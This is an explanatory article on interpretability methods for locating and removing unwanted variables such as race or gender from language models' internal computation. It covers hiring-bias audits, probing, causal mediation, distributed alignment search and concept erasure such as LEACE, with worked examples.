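# Removing Unwanted Variables from the Internal Computation of Language Models

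## What it means to remove a variable from a model's computation

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Organisations use these models to write and to make or help make decisions, such as which applicants to interview, which loans to approve, or which of two answers is better. These decisions can depend on variables that should not affect them, such as an applicant's race, the length of an answer or a confident tone. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between input and output, have developed ways to find where a model represents such a variable and to edit the computation so that the variable no longer affects the result.

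*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave fourteen models a job posting and a candidate profile and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to call the candidate. The study used 24,024 pairs of profiles with the same education, employment history, age and gender, but with a distinctively Black name in one and a distinctively White name in the other. Two inputs that differ only in the variable of interest, here the name, form a counterfactual pair. GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, none significantly favoured White names and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The name affects more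 decisions than these gaps show, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total.

In newer models the average effect is hard to detect. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of demographic signals on the scores or ranks that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to CVs. But both models' results varied between runs, which could hide a small bias. Across seven runs on the same CVs, an average run left out about 30% of GPT-6 Luna's usual top-five candidates and 18% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. A counterfactual pair also isolates the effect of race only if nothing else differs between the two CVs, and changing a name can change its length, rarity or spelling as well as the race it signals. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026),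 an audit of a CV sorter in actual use, found that swapping the name moved a score by about 0.6 points out of 100, close to the effect of changing the phone number.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes its values from those of the layer before it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽ˡ⁾ stands for the values at layer l. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

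In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), which studies mortgage decisions, examines the residual stream at the final token because information about the applicant's name, income and credit score has accumulated there by the time the model produces its answer. The last activation at that position yields a score for every possible next token, and a résumé screener answers Yes if the score for "Yes" is higher than the score for "No".

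To edit the computation, a researcher stops it partway, changes some of these vectors and lets the remaining layers run on the changed values.

### Variables and interventions

A high-level variable is a quantity that a person can understand and that the model may compute and use, such as race, years of relevant experience, or the confidence of a sentence. The entries in an activation are not labeled with these variables. To state claims about such variables exactly, researchers write down a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the others. Input variables depend on no other variable, output variables have no other variable depending on them, and the rest are intermediate. A hard intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with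 a constant, and the variables downstream change accordingly.

*Causal Abstraction for Interpretable, Debiased, and Accessible Language Models* (Zur, 2023) gives the example of a fact-checking model that is biased toward confident statements. One intermediate variable, A, records whether the input sentence is factual, and another, B, records whether its tone is confident. The model outputs "true" if A or B holds. "The sky is maybe red?" is neither factual nor confident, so the output is "false". If an intervention sets B to "confident" without changing the sentence, the output becomes "true". Changing the input to "The sky is surely red!" has the same effect.

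Removing B means fixing it at the same value for every sentence. Any constant makes the answer independent of tone, but the choice of constant matters. Fixing B at "not confident" makes the output equal A, so the model checks facts properly. Fixing it at "confident" makes the model answer "true" to every sentence, which is useless for checking facts.

The résumé screener has a similar structure. Its inputs are the name and the rest of the résumé, its intermediate variables include the race that the name suggests and the applicant's fit for the job, and its output is Yes or No. This structure is a hypothesis about the network, and only experiments can determine whether any part of the activations behaves like the race variable.

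### Presence and use

A variable is present in a model's activations if one can work out its value from them. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to read the variable from the activations. The model uses the variable if changing it internally would change the output. Joshi and colleagues treat use as a stronger claim than presence because it concerns the effect of an intervention. A successful probe shows only an association, which does not establish use.

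Tripathy and Buckmann found that a model's internal computation carried information about the race associated with a name, with almost no sign that the model used it in its decisions. They gave Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a Black- or White-associated name, and approval rates matched. Yet the average difference between the two groups' residual streams grew layer by layer, from zero to a length of about 1,200 just before the last layer. Comparisons between names of the same race did not explain this growth. When the researchers multiplied the difference by 5 to 40 and added it back at sensitive middle layers, they reversed nearly all decisions in one demographic direction and few in the other. These reversals show that the information can change the model's decisions when strongly amplified, but not that the model relies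 on it in ordinary operation.

Other experiments show the same gap on other tasks. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where the model had answered wrongly, a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and split those activations into thousands of component features. The features that weighed most in the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those to which the model's own True or False answer was most sensitive. Deleting features from the overlap flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues had found in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) that, in the language model BERT, how well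 a probe reads a property does not track how much the task depends on it.

Low probe accuracy does not prove that a variable is absent, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. When researchers swapped some middle-layer activations between images, the models' count changed, although probes could read little about the count from those activations. So someone who wants to remove race from a hiring decision cannot choose where to edit by probe accuracy alone, or conclude that the edit worked because a probe fails to detect race afterward.

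### Everywhere, or for one decision

Removing a variable can mean erasing it from the activations, so that no later layer can recover it, or leaving it in place and blocking its effect on one output. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, draws a similar distinction with a drug that causes headaches. A manufacturer who eliminates this side effect deactivates the causal path from the drug to headaches, but patients can still get headaches for other reasons.

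Blocking changes the screener less than erasure does. The model can still use an applicant's gender to write "she" in the letter that follows, but gender no longer affects the Yes or No. Zur likewise frames debiasing as cutting the link between gender and output only where gender should not matter. The argument for full erasure is that a blocked variable can start affecting the output again. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma-3 consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 extra parameters in a single layer, and they attribute such fragility to models suppressing racial information without eliminating it. However, erasure also removes every legitimate use of the variable.

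### Unwanted for which task

An unwanted variable is one that should not affect a given decision, even if it helps predict the right answer. Whether a variable is unwanted depends on the decision. A model needs gender to choose "she" after "Maria said that". *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) uses the prompt "The nurse said that", which doesn't give the nurse's gender, so a strong preference for "she" reflects a stereotype about the profession. In hiring, gender should normally not count at all.

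Even in hiring there are exceptions, as Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. Under US law, for example, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. Their own 16,000 questions include 8,000 whose right answer distinguishes between groups, and they found that existing ways of reducing bias can make models worse at these. Some of those answers rest on contested values, for instance about affirmative action, and Wang and colleagues let users choose the parts of the test that suit their purpose.

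In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) switched off neurons in models answering the same kind of question. Switching off the neurons most associated with treating groups differently reduced correct answers by 17% on average in cases that call for different treatment, and switching off those associated with equal treatment reduced them by 35% in cases that call for equality. An edit aimed at one kind of case could therefore harm answers in the other.

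### How much of the effect remains

Suppose a screening model scores résumés out of 100, and the applicant's name affects the score in two ways, through an internal race variable and through the name's unfamiliarity. The total effect of the name is the change in the score when the name changes and everything downstream of it can change as well. The scores below are invented and are for one résumé.

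| | Race variable at its value for the White name | Race variable at its value for the Black name |
|---|---|---|
| White name | 70 | 64 |
| Black name | 68 | 62 |

Without any intervention, the screener gives 70 to one version and 62 to the other, a total effect of −8. If we hold the race variable fixed and change only the name, the score falls from 70 to 68 or from 64 to 62, depending on the value at which we hold it, so an effect of −2 remains. Pearl calls this the controlled direct effect and defines it as the average of Y(x₁, z) − Y(x₀, z), where Y is the output, x₀ and x₁ are the two values of the input, and z is the fixed value of the intermediate variable. "Direct" only means that the effect doesn't pass through the variable held fixed. Here the remaining two points come from the name's unfamiliarity, so even an exact edit to the race variable won't remove them.

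The remaining effect can also depend on the value at which the race variable is held. If the bottom-right score were 64 instead of 62, the total effect would be −6. The remaining effect would then be −2 with the race variable held at its White-name value and zero with it held at the other value. The separate effects would also no longer add up to the total, because changing only the race variable would lower the score by 6 points and changing only the name would lower it by 2. Pearl notes that this dependence on the held value arises in nonlinear systems, and language models are nonlinear. Geiger and colleagues define the same effects for neural networks by running the model on both inputs and copying an intermediate activation from one run into the other.

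The intermediate variable can also be text the model writes, rather than an activation. In *Thought Branches* (2025), a model wrote out its reasoning before deciding on a résumé. In a regression, the kinds of sentence in that reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male candidates across eight résumés. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight.

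Some of the paths from an applicant's race, rather than their name, to the model's output may be legitimate. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) separates the part of the effect that passes through education and work experience from the part that passes through name and address. US employment law can excuse the effect through education and experience as a business necessity. Name and address are proxies, details from which one can infer race, and the paper treats the effect through them as impermissible. A gap between groups does not show which part of the effect produced it, and removing a race variable from the model would not equalise results for applicants whose experience differs.

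### The alternatives to editing

Some alternatives are simpler than changing activations. One can delete words that reveal the variable from the input, but proxies remain. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that models still favoured one group based on languages and hobbies after names were removed, and in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) gender remained strongly recoverable from German résumés without names or gendered wording. Deletion is also error-prone. The CV sorter in *Prioritize, Don't Decide* at first missed any name with a middle initial. Instructing the model to ignore race is easy, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that such instructions fail once the prompt contains realistic hiring details. One can also retrain the model on balanced data, in which names and outcomes are uncorrelated, but this changes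 the weights, and the result is hard to predict. Gao and colleagues suspect that later training turned a preference for White names into one for Black names. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared models before and after instruction training and found that these traits had more influence afterwards. Retraining can also harm unrelated abilities. When Zur trained an image-and-text model to prefer one kind of caption, its accuracy on a separate image test fell from 61% to 41%. Internal editing acts after the model has inferred the variable, from whatever clue, so nobody has to list the proxies in advance, and one can switch the edit on for a single task. However, it requires finding the variable in the activations, and companies that sell their models as a service seldom give access to them.

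## Finding where a model represents the variable

To locate a variable, a researcher must identify a layer, a token position and the part of the activation vector that represents the variable there. That part can be a few neurons, which are single entries of the vector, or a direction or subspace that combines many entries. Researchers usually apply one method at many layers and positions and keep those where it works best. Some methods only compare activations from ordinary runs. Others replace activations and measure the change in the output, which takes more computation but also tests whether the model uses the part identified.

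### Differences in means and probes

The simplest method takes inputs from two groups, such as résumés with Black names and résumés with White names. The researcher records the activation at the same layer and token position for every input, averages the activations within each group, and subtracts one mean from the other to get a vector, d = μ₁ − μ₀. The direction of d estimates where the variable lies, and its length measures the distance between the two means. The method requires no training. If the inputs are counterfactual pairs, meaning résumés that are identical except for the name, the rest of the résumé cancels in the subtraction.

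A difference in means misses any variable that leaves the average unchanged. Suppose that along some direction one group's activations are all 0, while half of the other group's are +1 and half are −1. The groups are easy to tell apart, but their means are equal. With more than two groups, one vector may also not be enough, because the means of three groups can differ along two dimensions.

A linear probe uses the same activations, each with a label. It learns weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for activations h from one group and negative for those from the other. This gives a direction, w, and an accuracy on examples not used in training. The direction w is the best one for predicting the variable from an activation, but it can differ from the direction in which the activation moves when the variable changes.

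An invented example with two neurons shows the difference. The first neuron holds race (0 or 1) plus years of experience, and the second holds years of experience alone. If both groups have the same average experience, the difference in means is (1, 0). The best probe subtracts the second neuron from the first, which recovers race exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). The second neuron carries no information about race, but subtracting it cancels out experience. Deleting the probe's direction from the activation (race + experience, experience) would leave both neurons holding experience + race/2. The probe would then fail, even though race would still be present at half strength.

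Neither method tests use. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, the two groups' activations differed greatly while approval rates matched.

### Swapping neurons and attention heads

Causal mediation analysis intervenes on one component at a time. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* treats each neuron, or each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between token positions), as an intermediate variable between the prompt and the output. The data are prompts and a change to each prompt that sets the variable, such as replacing "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that". The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but gives one component the activation it had on the changed prompt. The result is a score for every component, the natural indirect effect. Sae Lim, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Annotation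 Bias in Natural Language Understanding*, write it as

NIE(z) = average over prompts u of [ y(u with z swapped) / y(u) − 1 ],

where z is the component and y measures the bias in the output. Suppose y is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", and equals 0.20 for the nurse prompt. If swapping one neuron raises y to 0.25, that neuron's effect on this prompt is 0.25/0.20 − 1, or 25%.

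The survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023) summarizes this work as showing that gender bias effects are concentrated in a small part of the network, and that components can strengthen or suppress one another's effects. *What Changed?* (2022) found that in GPT-2 models, the neurons with the largest effects were mostly in the first two layers, including the layer that turns words into vectors. The most influential attention heads, however, were in different layers in different versions of the model. Someone who retrains a model, even to reduce its bias, therefore has to locate the variable again.

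Some variables can't be changed with a simple edit to the text. Sae Lim and colleagues studied BERT on a task where it must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to answer yes when the sentences share many words. Changing the overlap would mean rewriting the sentences, so the researchers averaged BERT's activations over 115 examples with very high overlap and swapped in the average. The neurons with the largest effects were mainly in the last few layers, and setting the top 700 to zero made the model more robust on test sets where the shortcut fails. This is compatible with the GPT-2 result because the variable is different, and Sae Lim and colleagues left out the word-embedding layer and looked only at the position BERT uses for its final classification.

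Testing components one at a time can miss a variable that has a backup. If two heads both carry the applicant's race and later layers need only one of them, swapping either head alone does not change the output. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point to this weakness when they find that measuring each effect exactly, one at a time, does not always identify the best set of connections. The method is also slow, because each component needs its own run. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects in a small, fixed number of runs, but the estimates can be poor.

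### When another variable changes too

With all of these methods, the researcher attributes whatever differs between two sets of inputs to one variable. If a second variable, a confounder, changes along with the first, the researcher may locate the wrong one. Suppose toxic language raises the first entry of an activation by 1 and political content raises the second by 5. If 80% of toxic replies but only 20% of harmless ones concern politics, the difference in means is (1, 3), because 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. That vector points mostly toward politics. Comparing toxic with harmless replies on the same topic would give (1, 0).

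*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in mediation analysis. Two small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, completed prompts from a toxicity dataset, and GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's completions and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers then estimated how much of a prompt's effect on toxicity passed through each of the model's MLPs, the blocks that process one token position at a time. Bloomz has 25 MLPs and Phi-3-mini has 33.

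A second estimate weighted the examples so that topic was no longer associated with the content of the prompt. Toxicity then looked less localised, with the effect spread more evenly over the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. An engineer who trusted the first estimate might therefore have edited a few blocks and left much of the cause in place.

The experiment is preliminary. Its "topics" are three clusters of prompts, whose toxicity rates ranged only from 6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% in Phi-3-mini. Fotouhi and colleagues also worked from recorded runs and left for later the obvious test of switching off the blocks to see whether toxicity falls. Adjusting for topic clearly changes the map, but we don't yet know whether the adjusted or the unadjusted map is right.

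Race in résumés also has confounders, because names in real applications correlate with colleges, neighbourhoods and employment histories. Counterfactual pairs remove those correlations, but the names themselves can still differ in ways other than race. Tripathy and Buckmann partly checked for such differences by comparing names of the same race.

### Distributed alignment search

Swapping single neurons also fails when a variable is spread across several. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search (DAS) for this case in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS learns which subspace of the activations holds the variable, using examples of the output each swap should produce.

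1. Write down a causal model of the task. Choose one of its variables, a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions for the subspace.
2. Draw pairs of inputs, a target and a source (most papers call the target the "base"). Use the causal model to work out y*, the answer the target should get if the variable took the source's value.
3. Start with random directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. They define P, which keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace, and P⊥, which keeps the rest.
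4. Run the model on both inputs, form H′ = P⊥H(target) + P H(source), and run the remaining layers on H′.
5. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to reduce the loss, L = −average of log p(y* | H′), where p is the probability that the model gives to y* after the swap. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model's answer after the swap equals y*. Researchers should compute it on pairs they did not use for training.

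A two-neuron network from the same paper is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it should answer Yes only if both are 1. Here x₁ can stand for "has the degree" and x₂ for "has the licence". The neurons compute

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and the network answers Yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The target is an applicant with a licence but no degree, with activation (−0.34, 0.94), total 0.60 and answer No. The source has both, with activation (0.60, 1.28), total 1.88 and answer Yes. Giving the target the source's value for the degree should produce a Yes.

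Copying only the first neuron from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which totals 1.54, so the answer is No. Copying only the second gives a total of 0.94, so the answer is still No. But having a degree moves the activation along the direction v = (0.94, 0.34). The source's position along v is 0.94 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 1.28 = 1, so P H(source) = (0.94, 0.34). The target's position along v is 0, so P⊥H(target) is the whole target activation, (−0.34, 0.94). The sum is H′ = (0.60, 1.28), which totals 1.88, so the answer is Yes, as the causal model predicts.

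This network has 16 combinations of target and source, and swapping along v gives the right answer for all of them. Swapping the first neuron, which is the wrong place, gives the right answer for 15 (94%). Leaving the activation unchanged gives the right answer for 12 (75%), because most swaps shouldn't change the answer. An accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the score for leaving the activation unchanged.

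This matters for weak biases, which rarely change the model's answer. In a hiring model, the target could be a résumé with a White name, the source the same résumé with a Black name, and y* the model's answer to the source. In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in about 15% of such pairs, so an edit with no effect would score about 85%. Only the pairs where the answer changed can be used to find where race acts. If a variable never changes the answer, DAS cannot learn where it is represented, even if a probe can easily decode it.

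### Running the search on a language model

The subspace can be as small as a single direction. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) searches for two-valued variables by training one direction for each candidate layer and token position. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used DAS to find subspaces for race in admissions and hiring decisions.

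Choosing the number of dimensions by hand could in principle take 1,024 searches for an activation with 1,024 entries. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had the search learn the number along with the directions. They applied it to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of saying whether a price lay between two bounds. Alpaca's activations behaved as if it computed two yes-or-no variables, whether the price was above the lower bound and whether it was below the upper one. Random directions scored about 50% on this causal model. The researchers also trained the search at the token just before the price, where the method should find nothing because the model has not yet processed the price.

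DAS still needs a layer and token position, and trying them all takes a lot of compute. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) narrows the search with a faster comparison. It swaps activations at every candidate place and records how the output changes. For each variable in the causal model, it also computes how the output should change. An optimal transport algorithm, which matches two collections with the least total mismatch, then pairs the variables with the places that have the most similar effects. DAS runs only at the best matches. On multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-2B, this guided search took about a twentieth of the time of the full search and came close to its accuracy.

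### What a high score leaves open

DAS can rule out some hypotheses. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. When they tested the hypothesis that the network first works out whether each pair matches, the best subspace scored 100%, while the best result with whole neurons was 73%. No subspace scored above 55%, which is close to chance, under the hypothesis that the network only stores the first object.

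A subspace can score perfectly even if researchers have misidentified the variable it stores. In their second experiment, a BERT model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with 100% accuracy for the relation between the two words. Searching inside that subspace, the researchers found that it split into parts that stored the words themselves, and swapping the word identities there worked in 97% to 98% of cases. The subspace contained what the model needed to work out the relation, but it may not have contained the relation itself. Similarly, a subspace that passes the test for race could hold the applicant's name, and editing it could damage the model's ability to address the letter correctly.

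Training the search can also produce some accuracy by itself. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed their task at chance, DAS's accuracy also stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. A wider layer has more random structure that the search can use. Comparing a result with random directions, as Wu and colleagues did, doesn't detect this effect, so one has to run the whole search on a network with random weights.

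Chang and colleagues point out that high accuracy supports the match between the variable and the subspace only on the pairs tested, and does not prove that the whole network follows the causal model.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Before 2025, researchers mostly compared these methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to provide common tasks and measures. One half ranks methods for finding the components and connections that a task needs. The other half evaluates methods for locating a given variable, and scores them by interchange intervention accuracy on nearly all tasks. The variables include the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the continent of a city, and the carried 1 in an addition such as 17 + 25. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B,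 and the test uses only examples that the model answers correctly.

Each method divides up an activation in its own way. One uses the individual neurons, and another uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For both, the researchers trained a mask to select the neurons or features that, when swapped, best reproduce the change in the variable. DAS instead learns directions for the variable from the start. As a baseline, the researchers also swapped the whole activation.

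The table shows revised scores for three variables, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reprint them in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the correct option, Gemma-2 2B | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 2B | Carried 1, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
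| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. One exception was the carried 1 in Gemma-2, where every method scored about 30% on average and selected neurons were slightly ahead of DAS. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carry, or may represent it in a form that no linear direction captures.

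DAS's lead is unsurprising, since it is the only method that fits its directions to the variable. The autoencoders were pretrained, and their features were the same for every task. The result therefore gives little evidence about how useful autoencoders are when nobody knows which variable to look for. A model also plausibly needs the benchmark's variables to get the answer right. An unwanted variable like race may affect the output much less, and the benchmark does not test whether any of these methods would find such a variable or whether it could be safely removed.

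### Results since the benchmark

In the 2025 shared task, one team improved on DAS by using a nonlinear map from activations to variables. On Llama-3.1, average accuracy rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country, but did not improve for the carried 1. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method might find variables that the model does not contain, and ask for further checks.

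Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, had given a strong reason for that warning. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In an experiment, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on a language model with random weights that could not do the task. DAS is restricted to linear directions, which limits what it can find but also makes its scores meaningful. A higher score from a nonlinear map may not indicate a better place to edit when removing a variable.

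DAS requires the researcher to supply pairs of inputs with a correct answer for each swap, and usually a program that solves the task. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) replace these with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. They pair inputs at random and read the expected answer from the model itself. With equal data and training, their method did about as well as DAS on the benchmark's multiple-choice task but worse on the facts about cities, where the model's probabilities were less clear-cut. They also tested random subspaces, which scored 33% for the position of the correct option and 26% for the carried 1. By that measure, the whole-activation swap in the table is only about ten points above chance on both.

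Taking the expected answers from the model's own outputs suits the search for unwanted variables, because the aim is to find what drives the model's decisions, including its mistakes. Muratore and Mathis tested this on school science questions with Gemma-2. For 111 pairs in which the model had answered the source question wrongly, they checked whether a swap carried that wrong answer over to the target. It did for 86% of the pairs when they had trained the subspace on the model's own answers, and for 72% when they had trained it on the correct ones. Similarly, if a model's hiring decisions are biased by race, training on correct answers would give the search no examples of race changing a decision, because the correct answer does not depend on the applicant's race.

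## Erasing a variable so that it cannot be read out

Once researchers have found where a model represents a variable, they can try to erase it, which means changing the activations so that a chosen class of predictors can no longer read the variable from them. If no predictor of any kind could read race from the model's activations on a résumé, no later layer could use race either. An exact solution exists for linear predictors, but the results are less certain for nonlinear ones. In both cases, erasure can also remove information that the task needs.

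### From word embeddings to nullspace projection

The first attempts used word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. In *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in these embeddings and subtracted it from the vectors for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that even after this, a classifier could separate stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones, because words with similar stereotypes still lay close together.

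*Null It Out* (2020) responded by repeating the deletion, a method known as iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable from the activations, and take its weight vector w.
2. Replace each activation h with h − w(w·h)/(w·w). This deletes the component along w and leaves h in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which w·h = 0.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed activations. Repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common group.

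Repeating the deletion can also destroy information other than the unwanted variable. In the earlier example, one neuron holds race + experience and the other holds experience alone. Deleting the best probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves both holding experience + race/2. A second classifier can still partly predict race from that sum, so the procedure deletes the direction (1, 1) too. This sets both neurons to zero, which erases experience along with race.

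Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, tried to erase each word's part of speech, a variable with 18 values, from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. After 20 rounds, nullspace projection had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method removed 17 dimensions. They also report that applying nullspace projection at several layers of a transformer reduces its output to gibberish.

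Adversarial erasure instead trains a classifier to read the variable while training an eraser, or the model itself, to make the classifier fail. Elazar and Goldberg reported in 2018 that a newly trained classifier can often recover the variable even when the one used in training fails. A later version, R-LACE (2022), uses a linear classifier and erases with a projection. When Belrose and colleagues tested it on BERT, it came close to perfect linear erasure but took about a hundred times as long as their own method.

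### Linear guardedness

Belrose and colleagues found that linear erasure needs no search. Activations x linearly guard a variable z if no linear predictor, b + Wx, achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, whatever convex loss one uses. (The losses of linear and logistic regression are both convex.) They proved that this holds exactly when every entry of x has zero covariance with z. If z is a group label, the covariance is

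Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = P(z = j) × (E[xᵢ | z = j] − E[xᵢ]),

where zⱼ is 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else. All these covariances are zero exactly when every group has the same mean activation.

One half of the proof uses the convexity of the loss. A linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least the loss of its average prediction for that group, which equals its prediction at the group's mean. If all the groups have the same mean, this prediction is the same for every group, so the predictor can't beat a constant. In the other half, the means differ, and logistic regression can improve on the best constant prediction by changing its weights slightly along the difference in means.

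The theorem also explains why nullspace projection takes so many rounds. Each round deletes the direction that is best for classification, which was (1, −1) in the two-neuron example, but the group means differ along (1, 0). With two groups, deleting the direction along which the means differ makes them equal in one step.

Guardedness limits how much a predictor can reduce its loss, but it does not necessarily limit its accuracy. In the earlier example of two groups with equal means, one at 0 and the other split between +1 and −1, the best logistic regression outputs a constant. But if the groups are equally large, a rule that assigns everything above 0.5 to the second group is right 75% of the time. A rule that uses the distance from 0 is always right.

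### The smallest linear edit

Many edits achieve linear guardedness. If an edit has the form r(x) = Px + b, the covariance after it is PΣxz, where Σxz is the covariance between the activations and the variable. Any matrix P that sends Σxz to zero will do, including one that sends every activation to zero. LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, is the edit of this form that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

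r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation, and W = Σ^(−1/2) is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and their entries are uncorrelated. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions of WΣxz. (If Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations, has no inverse, pseudoinverses take the place of the inverses.) The formula centres and whitens the activation, finds the part that covaries with the variable, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a single variable whose covariance with the activations is the vector c, this simplifies to

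r(x) = x − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

Suppose the activations have two entries, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], and c points along (1, 0). The length of c cancels, so we can use c = (1, 0). The inverse of Σ is 4/3 × [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]], which gives cᵀΣ⁻¹x = 4/3 × (x₁ − 0.5x₂) and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 4/3. LEACE therefore subtracts x₁ − 0.5x₂ from the first entry and leaves the second unchanged. This moves the point (2, 1) to (0.5, 1), whereas an orthogonal projection would set the first entry to zero, giving (0, 1).

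Both edits remove all the covariance with the variable. The orthogonal projection replaces the first entry with zero, while LEACE replaces it with 0.5x₂, the best linear guess from the second entry. The second entry has no covariance with the variable, so neither does the guess. The average squared change is 0.75 for LEACE and 1 for the orthogonal projection. Some points move further under LEACE, such as (1, −1), which moves by 1.5 instead of 1, but points whose entries have opposite signs are less common when the entries are positively correlated.

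An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on the line x₁ = 0. Guardedness requires only that the edit delete the direction c, so the points can end up off that line, and LEACE keeps them closer to where they started. In the example with race and experience, LEACE leaves experience in both neurons, plus a constant in the first.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's activations for short biographies labelled with gender and profession. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, and a profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased activations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158. LEACE gives women's and men's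 biographies the same mean activation overall, which doesn't ensure that a classifier is equally accurate for women and men within a profession.

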